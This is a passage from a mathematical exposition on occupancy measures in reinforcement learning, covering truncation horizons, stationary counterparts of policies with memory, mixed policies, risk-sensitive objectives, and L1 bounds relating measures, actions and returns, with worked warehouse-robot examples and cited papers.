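steps. With the same numbers as before, this is 922. Their formula has no factor of 2 because they compare one policy's truncated return with its own full return, and it has 1/(1−γ) in place of 1/ln(1/γ), which is slightly larger and easier to work with. The proof considers a single infinite path and bounds the rewards after the cut. Since the bound holds on every path, it holds for every probability distribution over paths, and so for policies with memory as well. Kearns and Singh needed the horizon time as a yardstick for learning speed. They prove that an agent in an unknown environment can find a near-optimal policy using a number of actions that is polynomial in the horizon time, the number of states and the required accuracy.

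The horizon often enters such theorems as a factor in the final bound. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) studies an agent that starts with an overly optimistic model of its environment and corrects it with experience. The paper bounds the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal, and this bound is proportional to a horizon of Kearns and Singh's form, computed for an error of ε/6. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) analyses a learner that estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then plans as if the estimates were exact. Its proofs build on trajectory trees, which branch on every action at every step. With k actions, a tree of depth H has about k^H nodes, so the method needs a finite horizon. When the probability of failure is small, the paper's bound on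 the number of samples grows with H³ for finite-horizon problems and, up to logarithms, with 1/(1−γ)³ for discounted ones, so 1/(1−γ) acts as a horizon even when the process never ends.

In planning, truncation replaces an infinite problem with one that a computer can solve. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, model an AI system that recommends medical tests to a doctor, who learns how much each test matters by seeing its results. They compute the best recommendations for the first H rounds and allow any recommendations afterwards. If the loss per round lies between 0 and L, the computed plan does at least as well as the true optimum over the first H rounds and can lose at most γ^H L/(1−γ) afterwards, so its total shortfall is at most that amount. Guan and colleagues note that this bound is tight in the worst case. It again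 has no factor of 2, because losses cannot be negative. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the plan must cover 917 rounds. The table in their algorithm has about H^n entries for n available tests, or roughly 840,000 for two tests and 770 million for three.

In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) truncate an infinite game in which several players learn at once without seeing each other's policies. They seek an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint policies from which no player can gain much by committing in advance to a different policy. They run a finite-horizon algorithm on the truncated game, extend each learned policy beyond the cut in some fixed way, and show that this adds at most γ^H/(1−γ) to the error when costs lie between 0 and 1. The tail bound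 does not depend on the policy, so the proof covers all deviations at once, including those to policies with memory over the whole infinite game.

Yorulmaz and colleagues allot half of the permitted error to the tail, so their formula also contains a 2 and gives 986 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The number of learning episodes their algorithm needs grows exponentially with the horizon. For a fixed γ, truncation reduces the horizon to a multiple of ln(1/ε), and the number of episodes then grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but much more slowly than an exponential. With the values above, the exponent would still be about 986, which would require more episodes than any computer could run.

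### When a fixed number of steps is enough

The robot policy that left the dock at step H depended on the time step. A stationary policy cannot delay a change of behaviour in this way. In a finite environment, if two stationary policies agree over a certain fixed number of steps, they also agree over an infinite horizon.

**If two stationary policies in the same environment with n states have the same per-step distributions at steps 0 to n−1, they have the same occupancy measure at every discount factor.**

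Consider any state s that the first policy can reach, and take the shortest path of positive probability from a possible start state to s. This path never visits a state twice. If it did, we could cut out the loop, and the shorter path would still have positive probability, because a stationary policy acts the same way in a state whenever it arrives there. A path without repetitions contains at most n states, so it reaches s within n−1 steps. At some step t ≤ n−1, then, p_t(s) is positive, and we can read off the policy:

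π(a|s) = p_t(s,a) / p_t(s)

The second policy has the same p_t, so it takes every action in s with the same probability. The two policies therefore agree in every state that the first can reach. By the earlier induction over histories, they have the same trajectory distribution and therefore the same occupancy measure. Bergerault and colleagues' theorem about equal actions starts from the whole occupancy measure, but for stationary policies n per-step distributions are enough.

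The robot has two states, so steps 0 and 1 are enough to determine its action probabilities. Step 0 gives those at the dock, 0.6 and 0.4. At step 1, the probability that it is on the floor and stays there is 0.08, and the probability that it is on the floor and tries to leave is 0.32. Dividing each by their sum, 0.4, gives its action probabilities on the floor, 0.2 and 0.8.

One step fewer may not be enough. For example, an agent may be in a corridor of n states, where every action moves it one state forward until it reaches the last state and stays there. Two policies that differ only in the last state have the same per-step distributions at steps 0 to n−2 and first differ at step n−1.

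In an environment with 20 states, 20 steps of exact agreement thus prove equality. If the policies may have memory, guaranteeing even closeness at γ = 0.99 takes 528 steps. However, the 20-step result requires exact agreement. If the agent reaches a state within the first n steps with probability one in a million, a tiny error in p_t can hide any difference between the policies in that state, even though the agent may spend most of its later time there. The tail bound is therefore safer for distributions estimated from data.

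### Substituting the flow equations into themselves

Two policies can have the same occupancy measure even if their per-step distributions differ at every step. Consider an environment with one state and two actions, a_1 and a_2, with γ = 0.5. One policy takes a_1 at step 0 and a_2 at every later step. Another chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step. Both have an occupancy measure of 0.5 for each action, because step 0 has half of the total weight. Yet the L1 distance between their per-step distributions is 1 at every step, so the distributions don't agree over any initial stretch. The occupancy measures truncated at horizon H do approach each other, since the distance between them is 0.5^H, but we know this only because the environment is simple enough to add up both series.

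Laroche and colleagues use a second form of the argument, which starts from the flow equations and never compares per-step distributions. It gives another proof of a fact that Syed and colleagues establish for finite environments: any non-negative table d that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy read from it. Laroche and colleagues count visits without the factor 1−γ, but with it included, their proof runs as follows.

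Let π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s) wherever d(s) > 0, and choose π freely elsewhere. Then d(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s) for every pair. Write P_π(s′|s) for the probability that policy π takes the agent from s to s′ in one step. The flow equations become

d(s′) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_s d(s) P_π(s′|s)

The unknown d appears on both sides. Replace d(s) on the right by the whole right-hand side of its own equation:

d(s′) = (1−γ) [μ(s′) + γ p_1(s′)] + γ² Σ_s d(s) P_π²(s′|s)

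Here p_1 is the state distribution of π at step 1, and P_π² gives the probabilities of moving between states in two steps. Each further substitution adds one more step of π to the bracket and one more factor of γ to the remainder. After t substitutions,

d(s′) = (1−γ) Σ_{k=0}^{t} γ^k p_k(s′) + γ^(t+1) Σ_s d(s) P_π^(t+1)(s′|s)

The first term is the truncated part of π's own state occupancy, with H = t+1, and the second is the remainder. Summing the flow equations over all states shows that the entries of d sum to 1. Moving probability between states does not change this total, so the entries of the remainder sum to γ^(t+1).

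For every t, the table d and the true state occupancy of π are thus each the sum of the same truncated part and a non-negative remainder with total γ^(t+1). The distance between them is therefore at most 2γ^(t+1). This bound goes to zero as t grows, and the distance does not depend on t, so the distance is zero. Multiplying by π(a|s) extends the equality from states to state-action pairs.

For the robot's dock, the flow equation gives 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25, where 0.5 comes from step 0 and 0.25 is the remainder. Substituting once gives 0.65 + 0.10, and substituting again gives 0.705 + 0.045. The total stays at 0.75 while the part that comes from the robot's actual visits grows.

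Substitution builds up the solution one step of the policy at a time. Laroche and colleagues do this for continuous states and actions, using integrals instead of sums. The occupancy measure of a policy with memory also satisfies the flow equations, so the stationary policy derived from it has the same measure, although the two policies may behave quite differently from step to step.

### What fails without discounting

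Both forms of the argument rely on γ^H shrinking to zero. At γ = 1 it stays at 1, and the factor 1−γ makes every entry of the measure zero. An undiscounted measure is usually defined as either the expected number of visits or the long-run average of the per-step distributions.

The result about flow equations fails when expected visits are infinite. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where a_1 keeps the agent in the state and a_2 ends the episode. A policy with memory picks either action with equal probability at step 0 and takes a_1 at every later step. Its expected count is infinite for a_1 and 1/2 for a_2. No stationary policy has these counts. If a stationary policy takes a_2 with positive probability, the episode is certain to end eventually, so the expected count of a_2 is 1; otherwise, the count is 0.

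The proof fails at its first step. Dividing the count of a_2 by the count of all visits gives one half divided by infinity, which is zero, so the policy computed from the counts never ends the episode. The flow equation for the state becomes ∞ = 1 + ∞, which is true but useless. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation works and gives a policy that ends the episode with probability 0.0099 at each step. As γ approaches 1, this probability falls to zero, and in the limit the counts no longer match.

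Setting γ = 1 causes this failure only because it allows infinite visit counts. Laroche and colleagues show that if every deterministic stationary policy has a finite expected number of visits, then so does every policy. The substitution argument then works at γ = 1 too. Discounting makes the remainder vanish when γ < 1, whereas here it vanishes because the probability that the episode is still running after t steps goes to zero. No formula for H holds in all environments any longer, since some episodes take much longer to end than others.

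For processes that never end, researchers often use the average-reward measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the limit of (1/T) Σ_{t<T} p_t(s,a) as T grows. This limit does not always exist. For example, Laroche and colleagues describe a policy that alternates between two actions in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps, so the share of steps on which it has taken the first action keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

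Where the limit exists, the first H steps contribute at most H/T to the average over T steps, which goes to zero for any fixed H, so the tail has all of the weight. Suppose one robot stays at the dock forever, and another leaves it after a million steps and then stays on the floor. Their average-reward measures are at an L1 distance of 2, the largest possible, while at γ = 0.99 their discounted measures are indistinguishable in practice. Conversely, two policies can do opposite things for a million steps and still have the same average-reward measure. Kearns and Singh point out that a learner can therefore make up for its early mistakes under averaging but not under discounting.

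Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that under each deterministic stationary policy the agent eventually settles into the same group of states, wherever it starts. The measure then does not depend on the start, and the flow equations lose their start term. Substituting these equations into themselves yields no truncated part, only a remainder that never shrinks.

An average over finitely many steps can still approximate the long-run average, but the number of steps needed depends on the environment. Kearns and Singh give an example with two states and a single action. The agent starts in a state that gives no reward, and at each step it moves with a small probability to a state that gives a reward of R at every step for ever. If that probability is 0.001, the long-run average reward is R, but the expected average over the first 100 steps is only about 0.05R. The expected average takes about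 100,000 steps to come within 0.01R of the long-run average. Kearns and Singh therefore replace the horizon time with a mixing time, the number of steps after which a policy's average return stays close to its limit from every start state. Someone who does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the mixing time in advance, whereas computing the discounted horizon requires only γ, R_max and ε.

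The result for stationary policies in an environment with n states still holds without discounting, because its proof does not use discounting. If two such policies have exactly the same per-step distributions for n steps, they have the same trajectory distribution, and any average-reward measure they have is also the same.

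## Why can policies with memory have the same occupancy measure and still behave differently?

In the environment with one state and two actions, a_1 and a_2, step 0 has half of the total weight when γ = 1/2. The policy that takes a_1 at step 0 and a_2 at every later step therefore has an occupancy measure of 1/2 for each action. The policy that takes a_2 at step 0 and a_1 at every later step has the same occupancy measure, although the two policies disagree at every step.

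The two policies therefore have the same expected return under every reward function. Each entry of the measure is a discounted sum over the times at which the agent takes a particular action in a particular state, and different sets of times can give the same sum. Stationary policies cannot differ in this way, because they use the same action probabilities at every visit to a state.

At γ = 0.9 the two policies no longer have the same occupancy measure. Step 0 has a weight of 0.1, so the a_1-first policy's measure is 0.1 for a_1 and 0.9 for a_2, and the a_2-first policy's is the reverse. The L1 distance between the measures is 1.6. If a_1 gives a reward of 1 and a_2 gives 0, both policies have a return of 1 at γ = 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 the a_1-first policy has a return of 1 and the a_2-first policy has a return of 9.

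Other pairs of policies have the same measure at γ = 0.9. For example, an agent that takes a_1 only at step 0 has the same measure as one that takes it at steps 1, 22, 62 and certain later steps, chosen so that 0.9 + 0.9^22 + 0.9^62 + … is exactly 1. Such a schedule exists for every γ from 1/2 upwards. When γ is below 1/2, two different fixed schedules never have the same measure, because the first step at which they differ has more weight than all later steps combined. Policies that choose at random can still have the same measure as each other when γ is below 1/2.

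### The stationary counterpart

**For every policy, with or without memory, there is a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. In each visited state s, it takes action a with probability d(s,a)/d(s).**

For a policy with memory, this ratio is an average of its action probabilities over all its visits to s, with later visits counting for less:

d(s,a)/d(s) = Σ_t γ^t p_t(s) Pr(a_t = a | s_t = s) / Σ_t γ^t p_t(s)

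At γ = 1/2, the a_1-first policy and its mirror image have the same counterpart, which chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step. The theorem follows from substituting the flow equations into themselves. In these equations, the amount that reaches each state depends on how much discounted time the agent spends on each action in each state, not on when it took those actions or what had happened before.

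A policy with memory is converted to its stationary counterpart by averaging twice. In 1966 Derman and Strauch showed that every policy has the same per-step distributions as some policy whose action probabilities depend only on the state and the time step. This second policy takes action a in state s at step t with probability Pr(a_t = a | s_t = s), which averages over all the histories that lead to s at step t. It loses any connection between the agent's actions at different steps. Averaging over time steps as well gives the stationary counterpart, which also loses the timing of the actions. Only the average over time depends on the discount factor γ, so a policy can have a different stationary counterpart for each γ.

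Feinberg and colleagues trace the theorem to a lemma that Borkar published in 1988 for countably many states, and note that his proof also works for continuous state spaces. They also cite versions by Piunovskiy (1997) and by Feinberg and Rothblum (2012). Laroche and colleagues, who found the theorem in unpublished lecture notes, later wrote that they knew of no formal proof.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the same one-state environment as in their undiscounted example, where a_1 loops and a_2 ends the episode. This time the policy loops a fixed number of times and then ends the episode. With two loops and γ = 1/2, the expected discounted number of loops is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and the expected discounted number of endings is 1/4. The counterpart therefore loops with probability

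(3/2) / (3/2 + 1/4) = 6/7

and ends the episode with probability 1/7. It reaches step t of the episode with probability (6/7)^t, so its expected discounted number of visits to the state is 1/(1 − 3/7) = 7/4. Of these, 6/7 are loops and 1/7 are endings, which gives 3/2 and 1/4 again. If we treat the end of the episode as a further state in which nothing happens, both policies have an occupancy measure of 0.75 for looping, 0.125 for ending and 0.125 for the time after the end.

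The two-loop policy always takes exactly three actions. Its counterpart takes a random number of actions, averaging 7, and takes exactly three in only about 10 per cent of episodes. At γ = 0.9, the two-loop policy's counterpart loops with probability 0.70 and takes 3.3 actions on average. As γ approaches 1, this average approaches 3, but the number of actions remains random.

Laroche and colleagues prove that any finite sequence of states and actions that is possible under a policy with memory is also possible under its counterpart. The converse fails, as the looping example shows.

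The theorem is useful because much of the data in reinforcement learning comes from policies with memory, while many proofs assume a stationary policy. A hospital's records, for example, combine the decisions of many doctors. Researchers can often apply proofs about stationary policies to such data by treating it as if the stationary counterpart had produced it. To estimate this counterpart, they must weight each recorded action by γ^t. In the looping example, counting actions without these weights gives two loops for every ending, and so a looping probability of 2/3 instead of 6/7. The resulting policy's expected discounted number of endings is 1/2, twice the correct value. Laroche and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't carry over to algorithms that learn from whole trajectories, such as the Decision Transformer, which learns which actions occur in trajectories with high returns.

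### Mixed policies

Suppose that a mixed policy draws stationary policy j with probability λ_j at the start, and let d_j be that policy's occupancy measure. The measure of the mixed policy is then the average Σ_j λ_j d_j. Syed and colleagues observe that this average satisfies the flow equations because the equations are linear. The stationary policy

π(a|s) = Σ_j λ_j d_j(s,a) / Σ_j λ_j d_j(s)

therefore has the same measure, and so the same expected return, as the mixed policy. Syed and colleagues use this formula to convert the output of apprenticeship learning algorithms, which is often a mixed policy, into a single stationary policy.

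Suppose the warehouse robot tosses a fair coin at the start, with γ = 0.5. On heads, it follows a policy that always stays at the dock and would always try to leave the floor if it were there. On tails, it moves to the floor immediately and stays there. The heads policy has a measure of 1 for staying at the dock. The tails policy has 0.5 for moving from the dock and 0.5 for staying on the floor. The average of these two measures is the measure of the earlier stationary policy that stays at the dock with probability 2/3 and always stays on the floor.

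Averaging the action probabilities directly would give a robot that moves with probability 1/2 in both states. About 15 per cent of its occupancy measure would be on trying to leave the floor, which the mixed policy never does. With a reward of 1 for each step on the floor, its return would be 0.62 instead of 0.5. The mistake is to give both policies the same weight in every state. The correct weight of policy j in state s is

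λ_j d_j(s) / Σ_k λ_k d_k(s)

If the episode stops with probability 1−γ after each step, the weight of policy j at state s is the probability that the robot drew policy j, given that its last state was s. At the dock, the weights are 2/3 for the heads policy and 1/3 for the tails policy. On the floor, the tails policy has all the weight because the heads policy never goes there. Feinberg and colleagues prove that such state-dependent weights also exist for mixtures of deterministic policies in continuous state spaces. Averaging the action probabilities directly works if all the component policies have the same state occupancy, as they do when there is only one state.

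The stationary policy matches the mixed policy's expected returns, but not its behaviour in individual runs. In half of all runs under the mixed policy, the robot never leaves the dock, whereas under the stationary policy it is certain to leave eventually and is on the floor at step 10 with probability 0.98.

### Which objectives does equality preserve?

*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* describes the set of occupancy measures as a projection of the set of trajectory distributions, and the set of expected returns as a projection of the set of occupancy measures. Different trajectory distributions can therefore have the same occupancy measure, and different occupancy measures can give the same expected return. Policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected returns, satisfy the same constraints on expected discounted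 costs, and agree on any other function of the measure, but they may differ in anything else. The table compares the two-loop policy with its counterpart at γ = 1/2, where each loop gives a reward of 1 and ending the episode gives a reward of 0.

| Quantity | Two loops, then end | Loop with probability 6/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected discounted number of endings | 0.25 | 0.25 |
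| Variance of the return | 0 | 0.48 |
| Average return in the worst seventh of episodes | 1.5 | 0 |
| Chance of ending within three actions | 1 | 0.37 |
| Expected number of actions, without discounting | 3 | 7 |

The two-loop policy always earns 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so its variance is zero. If its counterpart makes N loops, it earns 1 + 1/2 + … + (1/2)^(N−1) = 2(1 − (1/2)^N), and N = n has probability (6/7)^n (1/7). Summing two geometric series gives

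E[(1/2)^N] = (1/7)/(1 − 3/7) = 1/4

E[(1/4)^N] = (1/7)/(1 − 3/14) = 2/11

The expected return is therefore 2(1 − 1/4) = 1.5, and the variance is 4(2/11 − 1/16) = 21/44, or about 0.48. The counterpart ends the episode immediately with probability 1/7, so the worst seventh of its episodes have a return of zero.

Memory can also increase the variance. With a reward of 1 for each step on the floor, the robot's mixed policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.25. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure has a variance of 0.15. Someone who knows only the occupancy measure cannot tell which policy is riskier.

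Researchers who study risk often use objectives that depend on more than the average return. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) describes two common ones. The mean-variance criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. The conditional value at risk is the average return over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent of all cases.

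Kastner and colleagues describe a similar problem with learned models of an environment. A model may give the correct expected return for every policy and still be misleading about risk. In their example, also at γ = 1/2, the true return is uniform between −2 and 2, while the model gives a return of exactly 0. The a_1-first policy and its coin-tossing counterpart show the same contrast if a_1 has a reward of 1 and a_2 has a reward of −1. The a_1-first policy has a return of 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − … = 0 in every run, while the return of the coin-tossing policy is uniform between −2 and 2, with a variance of 4/3.

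Policies with the same occupancy measure can also differ on objectives that concern individual episodes. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trading strategy that an investor will use only once. The investor cares about how that one run goes, not about the average over many hypothetical runs. The two give the same expected return, because the average of a linear function is the function of the average. If the objective is a nonlinear function F, applying F to the average distribution generally gives a different value from applying F to each episode's distribution and then averaging.

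Three policies in the one-state environment show how large the difference can be. Suppose that γ = 1/2 and the agent's goal is to divide its discounted time evenly between the two actions. The score is the entropy of this division, which is at most 1 bit.

- The a_1-first policy divides its time evenly in every run and always scores 1 bit.
- The coin-tossing policy divides its time in a random proportion, uniform between 0 and 1, and scores 0.72 bits on average.
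- A policy that picks an action at random at the start and repeats it forever scores 0 in every run.

All three policies have the same occupancy measure, 1/2 for each action, with an entropy of 1 bit. A researcher who judged exploration by this entropy would conclude that they explore equally well.

Mutti and colleagues work with finite episodes and undiscounted state frequencies. Of the objectives they list, only expected return, with or without linear constraints, has the same optimal policies for a single episode as for the average over infinitely many. The others are imitation by matching the expert's state distribution, exploration by maximising entropy, risk-averse control and learning a diverse set of skills. If F changes at a limited rate, the loss from optimising the infinite-episode average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes the agent will run, so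 it matters mainly when n is small.

They also compared the two approaches in small environments, with 1,000 runs each. In a 12-step imitation task, the expert divided its time between two states in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3. A policy with memory could track its visits and reproduce these proportions in every episode, while the policy that was optimal for the average distribution missed them in some episodes. The result was similar in a six-step exploration task, where a policy with memory could visit the states equally often in every episode. So a policy with memory can be strictly better at such a task than any stationary policy, even though there is always a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure.

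One response is to compare whole return distributions. Inverse reinforcement learning methods commonly look for a reward function under which the expert's expected return is at least as high as the learner's. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) replaces this condition with first-order stochastic dominance, which holds if the expert's return is at least as likely as the learner's to exceed every threshold. The method models the reward itself as random. It measures violations of dominance by how far the expert's cumulative distribution function lies above the learner's, integrated over all thresholds.

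In the looping example, suppose the two-loop policy is the expert and its counterpart is the learner. Their expected returns are equal, so the usual comparison shows no difference. The violation of dominance is 0.28, because the learner's return sometimes exceeds 1.5 and the expert's never does. If two return distributions have the same mean, dominance can hold only if they are identical. But dominance compares only returns, so it doesn't distinguish policies that behave differently and receive the same rewards.

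### Equality at many discount factors

The a_1-first policy and its mirror image have equal measures only at γ = 1/2, which suggests comparing policies at several discount factors. No fixed finite list is enough for all policies. Suppose one policy takes a_1 with probability 0.635 at step 0, 0.08 at step 1 and 0.8 at step 2, and then tosses a fair coin at every later step. Another tosses a fair coin at every step. The difference between their measures for a_1 is (1−γ) times

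0.135 − 0.42γ + 0.3γ² = 0.3(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.9)

so the measures are equal at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, but at no other discount factor. A longer polynomial gives a similar example for any finite list. With infinitely many discount factors, equality can determine the per-step distributions.

**If two policies have the same occupancy measure at infinitely many discount factors, and these accumulate at some point γ\* with 0 ≤ γ\* < 1, then the policies have the same per-step distributions at every step.**

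To prove this, fix a state-action pair and let c_t be the difference between the two policies' values of p_t(s,a). The difference between their occupancy measures is then

(1−γ)(c_0 + c_1 γ + c_2 γ² + …)

The c_t are at most 1 in absolute value, so the power series converges for every γ below 1. If the discount factors accumulate at 0 and some coefficient isn't zero, let c_m be the first such coefficient. The series is γ^m (c_m + c_{m+1} γ + …), and the bracket is close to c_m for small γ, so the series cannot be zero at arbitrarily small positive values of γ. This is a contradiction, so every c_t is zero. If the discount factors accumulate at another point γ\*, the same argument applied to the series in powers of γ − γ\* shows that it is zero throughout an interval around γ\*. A power series that is zero on an interval inside its range of convergence has only zero coefficients, so every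 c_t is zero in this case too.

Matching occupancy measures at infinitely many discount factors does not guarantee the same behaviour if those discount factors accumulate only at 1, because 1 is at the edge of the interval of convergence. For example, one policy alternates between a_1 and a_2 in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps, and another does the same with the two actions swapped, so they disagree at every step. Under the first policy, d(a_1) is 0.506 at γ = 0.98 and 0.499 at γ = 0.99, so it equals 1/2 somewhere in between, and there the two policies have the same occupancy measure. G. H. Hardy showed in 1907 that the series γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + … keeps oscillating as γ approaches 1, which implies that d(a_1) crosses 1/2 infinitely often.

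If we know a limit on two policies' memory, we can check whether their occupancy measures are equal at every discount factor by comparing them at finitely many. Suppose there are n states and each policy's memory has at most m possible contents, updated by fixed rules. For any state-action pair, the difference between the two measures is then 1−γ times a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and the numerator has degree at most 2nm − 1. Unless the numerator is zero everywhere, it is zero at no more than 2nm − 1 discount factors, so if the measures are equal at 2nm discount factors, they are equal at all of them.

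Policies with equal per-step distributions have the same expected total reward, even if the reward function changes over time. They can still behave differently, because these distributions leave out how an agent's actions at different steps are related. The policy that picks an action at random and repeats it forever takes a_1 with probability 1/2 at every step, and so does the policy that tosses a coin at every step. The two have equal occupancy measures at every discount factor, but the chance of taking a_1 at least once in the first ten steps is 1/2 under the first and above 0.999 under the second.

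In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that policies with the same occupancy measure can have different return distributions even over very short horizons. They construct a three-step process with rewards between 0 and 1, and an expert whose actions depend on the past. For every policy that uses only the current state and the time step, the Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the expert's is at least 0.5. By Derman and Strauch's result, one of these policies has exactly the expert's per-step distributions.

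### Putting time or history into the state

A policy with memory in one process can be a stationary policy in a process with more detailed states. If we define the state as the pair (t, s), any policy that depends only on the original state and the time step becomes stationary. The measure over the new states has the entries (1−γ)γ^t p_t(s,a), so for γ > 0 two policies have equal measures if and only if their per-step distributions are equal. Comparing these measures at one discount factor therefore gives the same result as comparing the original measures at infinitely many. The a_1-first policy and its mirror image now have different measures at γ = 1/2, and their L1 distance is 2, the maximum, because the new states include the time step of each action.

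Full equivalence requires the whole history in the state. Let h be a history of states and actions up to the current state at step t. Each history belongs to only one step, so its entries in the occupancy measure are

d(h,a) = (1−γ)γ^t Pr(h_t = h, a_t = a)

If γ > 0, dividing a policy's occupancy measure over histories and next actions by (1−γ)γ^t gives the probability of each history up to time t and the next action, so two policies have the same measure over histories exactly when they have the same trajectory distribution.

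This also covers mixed policies, whose initial draw is not part of the observed history. The robot that tosses a coin at the start behaves like one that moves from the dock with probability 1/2 at step 0 and then stays forever in whichever state it reached. Both robots have the same measure over histories, so an observer could never tell them apart.

Mutti and colleagues use the same construction to turn a single-episode objective into an ordinary reward, which the agent receives once its history is complete. The drawback is that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the original process has three states and episodes last 12 steps, the new process has more than 3^12 states, or over half a million.

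Often the objective depends on only part of the history. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the expert's reward function is known and add the total reward so far to the state and the time step. They prove that, for any expert, some policy using only these three has exactly the same return distribution. For each combination of the three, this policy takes each action with the expert's average probability there, just as the stationary counterpart does in each ordinary state. The return is the final value of the running total, so a policy that matches the distribution of the enlarged state at the last step also matches the return distribution. If the total can take too many values, they round each reward to a multiple of a small number θ. Over H steps, the resulting error in Wasserstein distance is at most Hθ.

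Lazzati and Metelli tested this on 50 random processes with two states, two actions and five steps. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to learn the expert's action probabilities in each state and time step. When the expert's actions depended on the past, the average distance between behavioural cloning's return distribution and the expert's fell from 0.099 with 20 demonstrations to 0.068 with 10,000, by which point it had almost stopped falling. For the method that also used the total reward, the distance fell from 0.081 to 0.005. When the expert's actions did not depend on the past, the total reward was unnecessary, and the two methods did about equally well with 10,000 demonstrations, with distances of 0.003 and 0.004.

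In text generation, the state is usually the sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) so far, so it already contains the history. A language model adds one token at a time, so each such sequence, or prefix, can arise in only one way. If two models receive prompts from the same distribution and have the same occupancy measure over prefixes and next tokens, they therefore give every possible continuation of those prompts the same probability.

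This holds only when the match is on the prefixes themselves, and some imitation methods for language models compare much less information. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) treats each complete response as one trajectory and describes it by eight features covering helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. Two models could have exactly the same distribution of these features without ever writing the same sentence.

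## What follows when two occupancy measures are close but not equal?

An imitator almost never reproduces an expert's occupancy measure exactly. If the L1 distance between two measures is small, the policies have similar returns under every reward function and choose similar actions in the states they visit often, but they can act completely differently in rarely visited states. Similar actions also imply similar measures, but this bound is looser by a factor of 1/(1−γ) because a single mistake can change every state that follows.

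### From measures to returns

The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1−γ. For two policies with measures d and d′, subtracting one return from the other gives

J(π) − J(π′) = Σ_{s,a} [d(s,a) − d′(s,a)] r(s,a) / (1−γ)

No reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, so

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R_max ‖d − d′‖₁ / (1−γ)

The warehouse robot's original policy has the entries 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20, and the policy that never tries to leave the floor has 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The L1 distance is 0.5, so at γ = 0.5 the returns differ by at most R_max. With a reward of 1 for every attempt to move and −1 for every stay, the returns are 0 and −1, so their difference equals the bound. The bound can always be reached by setting the reward to R_max wherever d is larger and −R_max wherever d′ is larger.

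If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the bound halves. The entries of d − d′ sum to zero, so we can subtract R_max/2 from every reward without changing the difference between the returns.

### From measures to actions

For stationary policies d(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s), and therefore

d(s) [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] = [d(s,a) − d′(s,a)] + π′(a|s) [d′(s) − d(s)]

Let Δ(s) be the local difference, the sum of |d(s,a) − d′(s,a)| over the actions in s. When we add up absolute values over the actions, the first term on the right contributes Δ(s). The other contributes |d′(s) − d(s)|, which is at most Δ(s). In a visited state this gives

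Σ_a |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)| ≤ 2Δ(s) / d(s)

Multiplying by d(s) and summing over the states shows that the average action difference, weighted by d(s), is at most 2‖d − d′‖₁. Policies with close occupancy measures therefore take similar actions on average, and the bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ).

Dividing by d(s) makes the bound weak in states the policy seldom visits. If we know only that the whole measures are within an L1 distance of 0.001, the bound at s is 0.001/d(s). (The factor of 2 drops out because any surplus of occupancy in one state requires an equal deficit elsewhere.) In a state with occupancy 0.1, the action probabilities differ by at most 0.01 in total. With occupancy 0.01 they can differ by up to 0.1, and with occupancy 0.0005 by up to 2, the largest difference possible.

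Suppose that in the state with occupancy 0.0005, a worker is standing in the robot's path. One policy stops and the other drives on. If the simulator doesn't model the collision and the next states are the same either way, the distance between the measures is 0.001. At γ = 0.99 with R_max = 1, the returns then differ by at most 0.1, when returns can range from −100 to 100. If driving on instead puts the robot out of service for good, and the situation arises at most once per run, the distance grows to 0.1. A rare mistake changes the occupancy measure substantially only when it has lasting effects on the modelled state.

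### From actions to measures

Suppose a learner has approximately copied an expert's actions. Let ε be the action difference Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)|, averaged over the expert's state occupancy d_E(s). If the expert is deterministic, ε is twice the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert.

Both state occupancies satisfy the flow equations with the same start distribution, so the start terms cancel when we subtract. With x(s) = d(s) − d_E(s), the remainder is

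x(s′) = γ Σ_s x(s) P_π(s′|s) + γ Σ_s d_E(s) [P_π(s′|s) − P_E(s′|s)]

where P_π and P_E are the one-step transition probabilities under the learner and the expert. The first sum carries forward the difference that already exists, and its absolute values total at most γ‖x‖₁. The second is the new difference that the learner's actions create, at most γε. So ‖x‖₁ ≤ γ‖x‖₁ + γε, or ‖x‖₁ ≤ γε/(1−γ). Adding the difference in the actions themselves, which is at most ε, gives

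‖d − d_E‖₁ ≤ ε/(1−γ)

|J(π) − J(π_E)| ≤ R_max ε/(1−γ)²

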